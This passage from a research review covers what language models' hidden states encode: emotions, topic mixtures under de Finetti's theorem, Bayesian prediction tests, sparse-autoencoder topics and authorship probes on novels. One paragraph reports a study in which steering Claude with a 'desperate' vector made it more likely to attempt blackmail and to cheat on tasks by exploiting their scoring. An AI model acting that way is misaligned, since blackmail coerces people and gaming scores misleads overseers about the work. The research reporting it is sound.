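| Sun and colleagues | Reddit comments | The writer's feeling, as raters judged it | Tone of the model's answers, and refusals |
| Choi and Weber | Reddit comments | The writer's feeling, as raters judged it | Tone of the model's sentence |
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Stories by Claude | A character's feeling | Claude's choices as an assistant |
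| Hollowell; van der Ben and colleagues | Stories by language models | A character's feeling | Not tested |

Only the two experiments on Reddit comments concern the feelings of a real writer, and their labels are readers' guesses. Someone who writes a grateful comment has usually also had something good happen, so a vector for gratitude could represent the event. In the stories, the writer is a language model instructed to portray an emotion, and the feeling belongs to the character. But prose about a desperate character tends to sound desperate, and the vectors could also reflect that tone. Texts in which a cheerful narrator describes an unhappy event would help distinguish these possibilities. Du and colleagues' data are the closest to this, since they include bad outcomes described in an enthusiastic tone, but the team did not use them to test whose feeling the models represent.

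Some evidence suggests that models keep track of who feels what. In the previous section's party stories, Pythia had to attach each attitude to the right name. Choi and Weber report that Sofroniew and colleagues found separate representations in Claude for the current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's emotion in a conversation.

Steering tests concern the model's own output, whatever text the steering vector came from. Choi and Weber, for example, steered Llama 3 70B toward joy or anger while it answered the prompt "Write one sentence." Three people rated the tone of 80 results from 1 to 10. The joyful sentences averaged 7.3 and the angry ones 1.1. But the angry sentences scored only 2.4 out of 10 for coherence, compared with 8.5 for the joyful ones, and about 40% of the recognizable words in the angry sentences were swear words. Raters would probably call garbled profanity negative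 whether or not the model was expressing anger.

When Anthropic steered Claude by adding the vector for "desperate", which came from stories about characters, Claude became more likely to attempt blackmail in a test scenario and to cheat on tasks by exploiting how they were scored. Adding the "calm" vector made both less likely. A representation of a character's emotion can therefore affect the assistant's actions as well as its tone, which fits the view of Marks and colleagues that the assistant is itself a character the model plays.

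Sofroniew and colleagues describe Claude as having "functional emotions", without claiming that it feels anything. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) accepts only part of this. It argues that emotions in people and animals reorganize attention, motivation and the speed of decisions, whereas the vectors in Claude only adjust its output. It also finds such clearly separate vectors hard to reconcile with neuroscience, because the brain activity that accompanies a human emotion varies between occasions.

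## Topic mixtures and the theorem that links them to author and sentiment

The experiments on sentiment and emotion show what hidden states contain, but not why training a model to predict the next word would lead to this. The most developed mathematical explanation is for a simpler latent variable, the mixture of topics in a document. Zhang, McCoy and colleagues (2023) tested this explanation on language models in *Deep de Finetti* and conjectured that it also applies to a document's author and the author's sentiment.

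### Latent Dirichlet allocation

Latent Dirichlet allocation, or LDA, is a statistical model of text that David Blei, Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan introduced in the early 2000s. In LDA, a topic is a probability distribution over words, and a topic mixture gives the share of a document that belongs to each topic. The model describes how a collection of documents could have arisen:

1. For each of K topics, draw a distribution over the vocabulary. A cookery topic might make "simmer" likely, and a law topic "statute".
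2. For each document, draw a topic mixture θ, such as 70% cookery and 30% law.
3. For each word in the document, draw a topic from the mixture, then draw a word from that topic.

If "boil" has probability 0.02 in the cookery topic and 0.001 in the law topic, its probability at any position in this document is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.001 = 0.0143.

The mixtures come from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α controls how evenly a document tends to be divided among topics. With five topics and α = 1, every mixture is equally likely, and the largest topic makes up 46% of a document on average and the second largest 26%. When α is lower, one topic usually dominates.

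Real documents aren't labeled with topics or mixtures, so fitting LDA means inferring the ones that best explain the words. When Zhang and colleagues fitted 20 topics to Wikipedia articles, the top words of one topic were "storm", "hurricane", "km", "winds" and "damage". The fit depends only on how often each word occurs in each document, because none of the three steps uses word order.

### Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem

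A sequence is exchangeable if its probability stays the same when its items are reordered. Words in an LDA document are exchangeable, and so are the words in the first section's toy reviews. There, the probability of "broke" followed by "great" is 0.70 × 0.005 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.045 × 0.01 = 0.000485, and the reverse order has the same probability. But the words are not independent. If they were, the probability would be 0.017 × 0.073 = 0.00124, more than twice as high. Seeing "broke" makes "great" less likely because both depend on the reviewer's sentiment.

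In this example a hidden variable makes the words exchangeable. De Finetti's theorem, which the statistician Bruno de Finetti published in 1929, runs the other way. Take any exchangeable sequence that could continue indefinitely. Its probabilities match those of a process that first draws a hidden θ and then draws every item independently from a distribution that θ determines:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ p(θ) p(x₁ | θ) × … × p(xₙ | θ) dθ.

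The integral averages over all values of θ, as the sum over sources did in the first section. To turn this into a prediction, write the formula for n + 1 items and divide both sides by p(x₁:ₙ), the probability of the first n:

p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁:ₙ) = ∫ p(xₙ₊₁ | θ) × [p(θ) p(x₁:ₙ | θ) / p(x₁:ₙ)] dθ.

By Bayes' rule, the part in square brackets is the posterior over θ, so

p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁:ₙ) = ∫ p(xₙ₊₁ | θ) p(θ | x₁:ₙ) dθ.

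The earlier items affect the prediction only through the posterior over θ. A model that predicts exchangeable text correctly must therefore act as if it had computed that posterior, even if θ appeared nowhere in its training. What it computes from the text so far must differ for any two openings that require different predictions.

To predict the next word under LDA, a model needs only the average share of each of the K topics under the posterior, because the word's probability is the sum of its probabilities in each topic, weighted by those averages. The uncertainty in these shares affects how much later words should change them. A recurrent network has to keep that information in its state, while a transformer can attend to earlier positions.

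The theorem also doesn't specify what θ is. It guarantees that a hidden variable accounts for the word frequencies, but that variable could be the topic, the author, the author's mood or all of these at once.

### Topics in artificial text

Zhang and colleagues first tested the prediction on text that is exchangeable by construction. They used LDA with five topics and a vocabulary of 1,000 words to generate 10,000 documents of 100 words each. They trained two small transformers on these documents: one that predicts the next word, and a version of BERT, which learns to fill in hidden words from the words on both sides. They then fitted a linear probe to predict each document's true topic mixture from the frozen hidden states, and tested it on 1,000 new documents.

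The table shows how often the largest topic in the predicted mixture was also the largest in the true mixture. The last column gives results for a simple model that learned one vector per word directly from the true mixtures.

| α | Next-word transformer | BERT | LDA | Word vectors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 82.8% | 83.6% | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| 0.8 | 75.5% | 51.5% | 82.6% | 80.9% |
| 1 | 70.5% | 46.6% | 79.6% | 79.4% |

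Guessing would score 20%. No method could get close to 100% at α = 1, because the two largest topics are often nearly equal and a document has only 100 words. By a rough calculation, even an observer who could see which topic produced each word would misidentify the largest topic in about one document in eight. LDA has the right form for this data, so it is a reasonable practical ceiling. The transformer scored nine points lower than LDA on the top topic but matched it on the whole mixture, with a squared error of 0.045 for both.

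BERT did as well as the transformer when one topic dominated and much worse when the topics were evenly spread. Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be because a next-word model updates its posterior after every word, while BERT predicts all the hidden words in a text from the same visible ones. They consider BERT's approach a less expressive form of Bayesian inference.

The last column shows that single words reveal the topics well, so the transformer might only have preserved the words, with the probe inferring the topics from them. To test this, Zhang and colleagues created five datasets, each from a different topic model, trained a separate transformer on each, and fitted probes for all 25 pairings of transformer and dataset. If the transformers only preserved the words, the probes should have recovered the topics in every pairing. They did well only when the transformer had been trained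 on text from the same topic model as the dataset, though the contrast was weaker for BERT.

This is good evidence that the transformer's states had become specialised for the topics in its own training text. It is not quite proof of a posterior, because text from another topic model is unfamiliar, and a network may process unfamiliar text badly for other reasons.

### Topics in newsgroup posts and Wikipedia articles

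The true topic mixtures of natural text are unknown, so Zhang and colleagues fitted LDA to two collections and used its mixtures as the target. The collections were 20 Newsgroups, about 18,000 informal posts to online discussion groups, and WikiText-103, a set of well-rated Wikipedia articles. The probes took as input the states of existing models, averaged over each document.

| Model | 20 Newsgroups, 20 topics | 20 Newsgroups, 100 topics | WikiText-103, 20 topics | WikiText-103, 100 topics |
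| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 61.4% | 42.3% | 86.7% | 73.9% |
| GPT-2 Large | 62.4% | 43.1% | 88.5% | 74.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 62.6% | 43.3% | 87.3% | 70.4% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 62.9% | 43.2% | 85.3% | 69.9% |
| BERT | 56.3% | 38.6% | 84.9% | 72.4% |
| Untrained GPT-2 | 27.3% | 13.8% | 58.1% | 32.9% |

With 20 topics, guessing would score 5%, but a probe on a GPT-2 with random weights reached 58.1% on Wikipedia. The untrained network has learned nothing about topics, but its states still preserve a lot of information about which words occurred, and the probe itself can learn that "hurricane" goes with weather. The gap between the trained and untrained networks is therefore the proper measure of what training added. For the best models with 20 topics, that gap is about 30 points on Wikipedia and about 36 on the newsgroups. With 100 topics, it is about 41 points on Wikipedia and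 about 30 on the newsgroups.

Even these gaps may overstate the effect of training. LDA computes its mixtures from word counts, so the fairest comparison would be a probe on word counts, but Zhang and colleagues report none for natural text. In the artificial documents, the closest equivalent to such a probe did about as well as LDA. Zhang and colleagues also found that topics could be recovered as well from early layers as from late ones, as one would expect if much of the signal came from individual words.

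The Wikipedia figures are also imprecise, because the probes were tested on only 60 articles and each article counts for 1.7 points. The differences between trained models therefore mean little, although a gap of 30 points is too large to be due to chance. The newsgroup test set had 7,532 posts, enough to establish that the next-word models beat BERT there. Llama 2 scored only about one point higher than the smallest GPT-2, despite having 56 times as many parameters. The choice of target may partly explain this, because a model's own division of text into topics need not match LDA's.

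One result bears on whether GPT-2 uses the topic information. Zhang and colleagues compared the model's perplexity, a measure of its prediction error, with whether the probe named the right topic at 701,243 positions in the newsgroup posts. After controlling for the document and the position within it, perplexity was 0.15 lower where the probe was right, compared with a fall of 0.78 from the start of a document to the end. The link is small and only a correlation, which could arise because passages full of typical words are easier for both the model and the probe.

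### What a hidden state has to keep

In *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, the 2024 paper behind the first section's general argument, Zhang and colleagues extended the idea beyond topics. They use the concept of a predictive sufficient statistic, a summary s of the text so far that predicts the next item as well as the full text does:

p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁:ₙ) = p(xₙ₊₁ | s(x₁:ₙ)).

The number of tosses and the number of heads form such a summary for a coin with unknown bias. The researchers identified three settings in which theory determines what the summary contains, then trained small transformers on artificial data from each.

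| Setting | What the summary must contain | Artificial data | What a linear probe recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exchangeable items | Statistics that fix the posterior over the unknown parameters | Numbers from bell curves, coin tosses and exponential waiting times | The statistics, even for data unlike the training data |
| A hidden state that changes at each step | Posterior over the next hidden state | Sequences of 64 symbols governed by four hidden states | The most probable state in 90.8% of cases |
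| A fixed list of hypotheses | Posterior over the hypotheses | Points from one of 784 rectangles | The right rectangle in 87.3% of cases after 20 points and 99.5% after 50 |

In the second setting, the transformer still has access to all the earlier input after processing one more symbol, so its state could still encode the previous posterior. But a probe on the later state recovered that posterior's top choice only 66.6% of the time on average, with wide variation between runs. The states seem to keep what the next prediction requires and discard the previous forecast.

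The memorisation check described in the first section supports the same conclusion, since the state at the tenth number held the summary and only rough traces of the previous nine. Some trace is inevitable, because every number carries information about the curve it came from. The check covers only the tenth position, but a transformer also keeps a state at each of the other nine, where attention can still retrieve the original numbers.

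### Extending the argument to authors

In the closing discussion of *Deep de Finetti*, Zhang and colleagues suggest that their analysis would extend most naturally to latent variables that depend little on word order, such as a document's author and the author's sentiment. They did no experiments on either.

The theory extends exactly to Andreas's encyclopedia. Each author draws propositions independently from a fixed set, so the articles are exchangeable, and the three author types form a fixed list of hypotheses. The theory implies that a perfect predictor must track the posterior over author types whenever the types lead to different predictions, and the probe's near-maximal score is consistent with this.

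Real authors are a harder case, because they often affect word frequencies through the topic. Suppose two critics use the same words on any given topic, but one writes mostly about restaurants and the other mostly about books. Once a model has inferred a review's topic mixture, knowing which critic wrote it would not improve the next prediction. The model therefore doesn't need to represent the critic separately, although a probe could still identify the critic from the topic. The author-topic model, covered in a later section, builds on this link by giving each author a topic mixture.

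The theorem gives a reason to represent the author as such only if the author has habits that persist across topics. Suppose the first critic writes "whilst" twice per 1,000 words and the second once per 2,000. After 1,000 words, the count of "whilst" alone would typically favour the right critic by about 3 to 1, and twenty independent habits of similar strength would leave almost no doubt about which critic was writing. The exchangeable argument covers these habits because they are differences in frequency.

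Learning any one of these habits reduces the loss very little, however. If the two critics are equally likely, learning this habit lowers the average loss by at most 0.00024 per word. In the toy reviews, revising the probability of "great" after "broke" lowered the average loss at a single position by 0.019, about 80 times as much. By this reasoning, a model should learn sentiment more readily than one writer's style, unless that writer has many such habits or many other people share them.

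Other habits, such as sentence construction and comma placement, depend on order, so an exchangeable model cannot represent them. We therefore have to measure how much of an author's signal survives shuffling the words, which the next section discusses.

### Extending it to sentiment

Sentiment can be detected fairly well with little information about word order, though negation is an obvious exception. On film reviews, a classifier that counted words and short phrases scored less than half a point below the sentiment neuron.

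But the theorem assumes one θ for the whole document, and sentiment can change from sentence to sentence. A reviewer may praise a kettle's looks and then complain about its switch. The second setting in the table above, where the hidden state changes as the sequence goes on, describes this better. It would also explain why the sentiment neuron jumps mid-review and why Radford and colleagues describe the neuron as an estimate of local sentiment.

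Sentiment also depends on topic. "Long" is praise for a phone's battery life but a complaint about the queue at a café. The thesis *Probabilistic topic models for sentiment analysis on the Web* points out that most earlier sentiment classifiers worked only in the subject area they were trained on, and that researchers had ignored the dependence between sentiment and topic. *Joint sentiment/topic model for sentiment analysis* (Lin and He, 2009) addressed this by extending LDA. For each position in a text, the model draws a sentiment label, then a topic from that sentiment's mixture, and then a word from a distribution specific to that sentiment and topic. The model needs no labelled reviews. According to *Dynamic joint sentiment topic model* (He, 2013), the only guidance it requires is about words whose polarity is the same in every subject area.

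Some invented numbers show what this means for a language model. Suppose that all four combinations of topic and sentiment are equally likely at first, that each review has just one of them, and that "long" has these probabilities:

| Topic | "Long" in positive text | "Long" in negative text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phones | 0.010 | 0.002 |
| Cafés | 0.001 | 0.008 |

If a review of unknown topic contains the word "long", the probability that the review is positive is 0.011 / 0.021, or 52%, so the word seems to give almost no information about sentiment. That probability drops to 0.001 / 0.009, or 11%, if the review turns out to be about a café, and rises to 83% if it is about a phone. A model that stored only one number for sentiment and another for topic could not make this correction, because it requires the joint posterior over topic and sentiment pairs.

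Words in the joint model are still exchangeable, so de Finetti's theorem applies. The theorem then predicts a representation in which sentiment and topic interact, which a single sentiment direction cannot capture by itself. Du and colleagues found large remainders after removing the shared sentiment direction. These remainders are consistent with such an interaction, but the study varied tone and audience and did not test for topic.

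Whether sentiment or topic comes first is also partly a matter of convention. In *Weakly-supervised Joint Sentiment-Topic Detection from Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2012) studied a version that draws the topic before the sentiment. They report that the two versions are equivalent unless the model includes a hierarchical prior, an extra layer of assumptions about how the mixtures vary.

### The objection that text is not exchangeable

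De Finetti's theorem does not apply to real text, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, because it requires every ordering of the same words to be equally probable. No competent language model gives the same probability to every ordering of the words in "the dog bit the man", which include "the man bit the dog". But Zhang and colleagues argue that parts of language are approximately exchangeable. A list of fruits means the same in any order, and sentences that contribute independently to a paragraph can often be swapped. They argue that a document's topics depend so little on order that the theorem remains a useful guide, and they offer the results on natural text as support.

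*Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) objects that work applying the theorem to topics in language models assumes exchangeability without shuffling the context to enforce it.

The reply is sensible, but it leaves the argument as an analogy rather than a proof. A stronger defence is that the conclusion does not depend on exchangeability. The general argument in the first section covers any perfect predictor, and in the experiments with changing hidden states, small transformers maintained the relevant posterior for sequences where order matters.

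Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, prove a related result that also avoids the assumption. They treat text as the product of discrete latent concepts c, which may influence one another in any way. Under certain conditions, the hidden state f(x) that a well-trained next-word model uses for its prediction is approximately

f(x) ≈ A [log p(c | x)] + b,

where the square brackets stand for the list of log posteriors over every combination of concept values, A is a fixed matrix and b a fixed vector. Such a state is a linear function of the log posterior, which would explain why simple linear probes work so often.

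Logarithms are convenient for the toy reviews because they let us add up the evidence from each word. Before any words, the log odds of a positive review are ln(0.70 / 0.30), or 0.85. Each "broke" subtracts 2.2 and each "great" adds 2.3, wherever it occurs. This suits a transformer, whose layers add their outputs to the residual stream.

The approximation is good when the text and its next word almost determine the latent concepts. This condition is harder to meet for authors than for topics, because a paragraph on hurricanes nearly determines its topic but may fit thousands of authors. The number of combinations also grows quickly. Three sentiments, 20 topics and 1,000 authors make 60,000 combinations, while a typical hidden state has a few thousand numbers, so the matrix A must merge many combinations. Liu and colleagues report results consistent with the theory in simulations and in Pythia,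 Llama and DeepSeek models.

### Do language models predict as Bayesians?

If models carry a posterior, their predictions should follow the rules of probability when the data are exchangeable. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested one such rule, the martingale property. For example, a model that has been given 50 coin tosses might assign heads a probability of 0.6. If it then generates the next 25 tosses itself, many times over, its predictions will change within each run, but their average across runs must stay at 0.6, because the generated tosses contain no new information about the coin. Every exchangeable predictor has this property, so a model without it is not exchangeable.

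Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and several GPT models up to GPT-4, all now old. Given 50 coin tosses, most models passed when they generated 25 more, with GPT-4 the main exception, but they failed more often when they generated 100. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test, and GPT-3.5 deviated in others. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on made-up patient records in ordinary language. They conclude that learning from examples in the prompt is not Bayesian.

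Long continuations are a severe test. A model that strays from the rule at 1% of steps will stray at least once in 22% of 25-step runs and 63% of 100-step runs. The team recognised the problem, kept the runs fairly short and discarded outliers. Its results rule out exact Bayesian prediction, but a model could fail these tests and still hold a useful approximation to the posterior.

In their reply, *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept the failures and use prediction error to measure how good the approximation is. Given 256 random zeros and ones, Qwen2.5 7B needed 0.020 bits more per symbol than an ideal Bayesian predictor, and the 14B version needed 0.011 more. For scale, a fair coin toss carries 1 bit. Both figures were calculated after mixing 1% of a uniform guess into the model's predictions as a safeguard. The models' predictions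 were also closer to the Bayesian answer than to the raw frequencies, most clearly after only a few symbols, when raw frequencies give unseen symbols zero probability.

Chlon and colleagues traced the dependence on order to positional encoding, the part of a transformer that marks each token's position. Small transformers trained without it gave the same predictions for every ordering, up to rounding error. But a model of real language needs word positions to process sentences, so some sensitivity to arbitrary order may be unavoidable.

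Their patching experiment tested whether the model uses the information it encodes, a question the topic studies leave open. A linear probe recovered the number of ones and the sequence length almost perfectly from Qwen2.5 7B. The team then copied a small learned subspace of the hidden state at layer 24 from one sequence into another with different counts. This restored 88% of the difference in the model's predictions, while copying a random subspace restored none. So for coin tosses, the model both encodes and uses the sufficient statistic. Nobody has shown the same for a topic mixture inferred from an article.

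Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, repeated the martingale test on ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in the prompt. Its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Putting five independently sampled answers in the prompt removed most of the drift. Stable average probabilities are necessary for the martingale property but do not prove it. Kim and colleagues suspect a feedback loop in which the model estimates its uncertainty from its own answers. The stable probabilities may therefore differ from the initial ones.

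Results on coins and quizzes apply only loosely to author and sentiment. One earlier finding suggests that approximation errors can be large for sentiment. A model that treats words as exchangeable would give "Wonderful" the same weight anywhere in a review, but adding it at the end brought the accuracy of the probe on the 2017 network close to chance.

### Sparse autoencoders as topic models

Probing for LDA's topics tests whether a model's topics match the ones LDA found. Zhang and colleagues proposed finding the model's own topics without relying on LDA's, and work on sparse autoencoders, which break hidden states down into features, has moved toward this goal.

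Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, adapt LDA to vectors. In their version, a document's vector D is a sum of many small contributions. For each one, the document's mixture selects a topic, and the contribution points along that topic's direction. Under some simplifying assumptions, the most probable explanation of D is the one that minimises

‖D − Wa‖² / 2σ² + β‖a‖₁,

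where the columns of W are the topic directions, a lists how strongly each topic is present, σ² is the amount of noise, and β sets the penalty on the total strength. This is also the standard loss for training one common kind of sparse autoencoder. Girrbach and Akata conclude that the features are better understood as themes than as controls for steering a model. *Beyond Top Words* (2026) likewise builds topics from autoencoder features of whole documents.

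The derivation shows that a sparse autoencoder would be the right tool if document vectors were sums of topics, but it does not show that they are. A writer's fondness for "whilst" could add a small vector in the same way, and this habit would count as a topic in the mathematics.

Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2025) provide evidence that this happens in *Model Directions, Not Words*. They ran the states of Gemma 2 9B through a sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 features, counted how often each feature was strongly active in a document, and fitted LDA to those counts instead of word counts. On summaries of US congressional bills and on Wikipedia articles, over 70% of the resulting topics had a correlation of at least 0.5 across documents with a topic from ordinary LDA. Almost none did on poems or on Reddit comments that express emotion.

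Zheng and colleagues say some of the feature-based topics reflect qualities that word counts miss, such as an argumentative style in newsgroup posts. For a poem by Phillis Wheatley, ordinary LDA identified religion and two broad poetic themes, while the feature-based version identified religion, race and cultural identity, and historical and civic concepts. When GPT-4.1 judged which set of topics described a document better, it chose the feature-based version over its word-based counterpart in 42 of 48 comparisons between methods. The results of a study with 68 people on two of the eight datasets broadly matched GPT-4.1's rankings.

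These topics can also steer the model, despite Girrbach and Akata's doubts about single features. Zheng and colleagues combined a topic's features into one vector and added it while the model continued the prompt "A text about". With a sports topic at low strength, the model described a book on local customs. As the strength increased, it wrote about the NBA draft and then college basketball.

The topics that a topic method finds in a model may therefore mix subject matter, tone and writing style. Style is probably underrepresented in this study's topics, because Zheng and colleagues first removed features they considered irrelevant, including low-level grammatical ones. Those features are among the most likely to distinguish two authors who write on the same subject.

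## Novelists told apart by a single hidden state

A model that has just read a paragraph of a novel might carry information about who wrote it, if the novelist's many small habits add up to a recognisable style. Sarfati, Moller and colleagues looked for this information in *What's in a prompt?* (2025), using out-of-copyright novels. They converted each novel to tokens and cut it into chunks of equal length, up to 128 tokens (roughly 100 words). The cuts ignored sentence boundaries, so a chunk could end on a comma or halfway through a word.

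They ran each chunk through Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model with 16 layers and no assistant training. After each layer they kept only the hidden state at the last token, a vector of 2,048 numbers.

### *Silas Marner* and *Mrs Dalloway*

The first test used George Eliot's *Silas Marner* (1861) and Virginia Woolf's *Mrs Dalloway* (1925). Sarfati and colleagues compressed each hidden state to 64 numbers with principal component analysis, trained a linear probe on 70% of the chunks and tested it on the other 30%.

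The probe did poorly on very short chunks and on states from the first few layers. Its accuracy rose above 90% with longer chunks and states from deeper layers. Three other models with 1 to 2 billion parameters showed the same pattern. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters also separated Herman Melville's *Pierre* from Jane Austen's *Emma* very well.

Sarfati and colleagues stress that authorship shows up in deep layers, not early ones. Part of the reason is that they looked at the last token's hidden state, and information from the rest of the text takes several layers to reach that token, as with sentiment in Di Palma and colleagues' experiments. A probe on the pooled states of all the tokens might distinguish Eliot from Woolf in the first layer.

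Probe accuracy can also rise steeply with depth when the probe has not found the intended property. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), probes for three kinds of reasoning went from near chance in early layers to 100% accuracy four-fifths of the way through a model, but differences in task format explained the entire result.

Sarfati and colleagues found that the probe's accuracy stopped improving once it used about the top 16 principal components of the hidden states. The difference between the two novels is therefore one of the larger differences among these states. A large difference in either subject matter or style would produce this result.

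They also estimated each novel's intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of coordinates needed to locate a chunk within that novel's cloud of states. This dimension stayed below 20 however long the chunks were. Longer chunks seem to separate the two clouds without making either more complicated.

### Thirteen books

A second probe, a small neural network with three hidden layers, had to identify which of 13 books a 128-token chunk came from. Twelve were in English, by six authors, and the other was George Sand's *Jacques*, in French, which served as an easy baseline. Given the language model's last-layer state for the chunk, the probe picked the right book 75% of the time, compared with about 8% for guessing. If it always identified the French book correctly, its average accuracy on the English ones was about 73%.

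The probe mistook a book for another by the same author far more often than for one by a different author, so its errors are more informative than its score.

| Author | Books | Confusion between the author's own books | Confusion with other authors' books |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hawthorne | *The House of the Seven Gables*, *The Scarlet Letter* | 45.6% | 3.3% |
| Woolf | *Night and Day*, *The Voyage Out* | 44.8% | 2.1% |
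| Austen | *Emma*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Sense and Sensibility* | 37.5% | 1.5% |
| Twain | *Life on the Mississippi*, *Roughing It* | 13.3% | 2.3% |
| Melville | *Moby Dick*, *Pierre* | 6.6% | 2.1% |

The probe confused *Emma* with *Pride and Prejudice* more than with *Moby Dick*, which would not be expected if it relied only on characters' names. Sarfati and colleagues conclude that it detects the author's patterns of vocabulary and syntax, which they call style.

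But an author's books often share subject matter too. Austen's three are about courtship among the English gentry, and both of Hawthorne's deal with guilt and the Puritan past of Massachusetts. Melville's two, about a whaling voyage and a family tragedy on land, are perhaps the least alike in subject, and the probe confused them least. We would expect this if the probe depended heavily on subject matter, but five authors are too few to settle the question, and Melville's prose also varies between the two books.

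### Scrambling the words

To find out whether the signal lies in vocabulary or in word order, Sarfati and colleagues cut each chunk into blocks of consecutive tokens and shuffled the blocks. With blocks of four, tokens 1 to 16 might come out as 9–12, 1–4, 13–16, 5–8. Blocks of one preserve none of the original order, while blocks of 32 preserve most of it, since a 128-token chunk keeps 124 of its 127 pairs of neighbours. They then trained new probes to separate scrambled Eliot from scrambled Woolf.

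| | Eliot, blocks of 1 | Eliot, blocks of 4 | Eliot, blocks of 32 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Woolf, blocks of 1 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Woolf, blocks of 4 | 100% | 95% | 98% |
| Woolf, blocks of 32 | 100% | 99% | 92% |

When both novels had the same block size, the probes scored 92% to 97%, with the highest score on the text that had no word order left. Vocabulary is therefore enough to tell these two novels apart, which fits Zhang and colleagues' conjecture that authorship depends little on word order.

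The hidden state carries information about order as well as vocabulary. When the two novels had different block sizes, the scores rose to between 98% and 100%, presumably because the probe could use the degree of scrambling as well as the author. In an earlier version of the paper, Sarfati and colleagues reported that texts scrambled at different scales were "perfectly separable" and concluded that order and syntax do affect the hidden state. It is hard to tell from these scores whether order adds any information about the author, because vocabulary alone already brings the probe close to 100%.

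Scrambling also keeps every name and topical word. A scrambled page of *Silas Marner* still contains "Silas" and "loom", so the test cannot separate an author's habitual vocabulary from the vocabulary of the story.

### Names, settings and translation

Character names could explain much of how novelists are told apart. Sarfati and colleagues print 15 sample excerpts of 16 tokens each from *Silas Marner*, and three name a character. If every 16-token stretch had the same one-in-five chance of containing a name, about 83% of 128-token chunks would contain at least one (1 − 0.8⁸). This estimate is rough because it relies on so few excerpts, but it shows how quickly such clues accumulate as chunks get longer.

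The two novels also differ in setting and period. Eliot set *Silas Marner* in an English village in the early nineteenth century, and Woolf set *Mrs Dalloway*, published 64 years later, in London after the First World War. A probe that detected rural life or Victorian English would do well without any information specific to either writer. The test would not reveal this, because the training and test chunks came from the same two books.

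Sarfati and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish the French texts of Gustave Flaubert's *Madame Bovary* and Victor Hugo's *Ninety-Three*. It scored 79% on the French texts and 82% on their English translations. The same probe scored only 63% to 65% on pairs that included Émile Zola's *Germinal*, so it had learned something particular to Flaubert and Hugo.

They also compared the difference between two authors' average states in French with the same difference in English. The two differences had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.5, much higher than two random directions would have.

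This result is evidence about how the model relates the two languages, but it counts against the idea that the probe detects style in a narrow sense. A translator replaces nearly all of an author's words, including the small grammatical ones that help identify many writers. The characters, places and events remain, as do some broader features such as imagery, the amount of dialogue and perhaps sentence length. A probe that works equally well on the translation probably depends on these, and the simplest explanation is that it has learned to distinguish the novels by subject matter, such as a doctor's wife in Normandy or the civil war of 1793.

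To control for topic, Sarfati and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 each write fiction in a nineteenth-century style on the same six themes, including guilt, sailing and marriage. Linear probes on Llama's hidden states separated the two models' writing with high accuracy. The shared themes rule out the simplest topic explanation, that the models wrote on different themes. But each model would have invented its own characters and settings, and the researchers do not describe removing names or testing the probes on a theme left out of training.

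The experiments also lack a comparison with simpler classifiers, so it is unclear how much the model's layers contributed to the score for Eliot and Woolf. *Represented but misread* (2026) includes such a comparison. It tests its authorship probes against classifiers that use short sequences of letters, single words and word pairs, or 14 surface statistics such as sentence length and punctuation, and against a probe on the average word vector before any layer has processed it. Sarfati and colleagues also did not patch or ablate anything, so it remains open whether Llama uses the information that distinguishes the novelists to predict the next word.

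### Books the model may remember

Famous novels appear many times on the internet, so a model might identify the author by recognising the book rather than its style or subject. Sarfati and colleagues think this unlikely for models with 1 to 10 billion parameters. When they gave their models passages from the novels, the continuations did not reproduce substantial parts of the text. They add that memorisation would not necessarily separate the hidden states.

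Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, used a more sensitive test on 200 books and 14 models. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as memorised if this probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token. For text published after the models were trained, probabilities stayed far below this threshold, except for copyright notices and popular quotations.

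Cooper and colleagues' sample included two of the 13 books. By this measure, Llama 3.1 8B had memorised 57% of *Pride and Prejudice* but only 0.6% of James Joyce's *Ulysses*, while the 70B version had memorised 84% and 76% respectively. A model with under 10 billion parameters can therefore memorise much of a classic. But they tested no model smaller than 7 billion parameters, and smaller models generally memorise less, so Llama 3.2 1B may have memorised very little of these books word for word.

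A model that cannot continue a page of Dickens may still recognise the book and name its author. The fiction by GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 is the best evidence that the probes do not need such recognition, because Llama could not have seen those texts.

### Testing on a novel the classifier has not seen

Hicke and Mimno (2025), in *Looking for the inner music*, designed their experiment to separate the author from the book. They split 81 English novels from 1839 to 1937, three by each of 27 authors, into sentences of 20 to 50 words. They then fine-tuned language models (trained them further) to read a sentence and write its author's name. The training sentences came from two of each author's novels. The test used 101 new sentences from each of those two novels and 101 from the third, which they had withheld from training.

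The two best models were Llama-3 8B, which named the right author for 61% of test sentences, and Flan-T5 XL, which scored over 50%. Both did worse on the withheld novels, though still about 6.5 times better than the 1-in-27 accuracy expected from guessing. Two older methods based on word frequencies also did worse on those novels. Some of what a classifier learns from a novelist's sentences is therefore specific to the book, and nothing prevented the probes for *Silas Marner* and *Mrs Dalloway* from relying on it.

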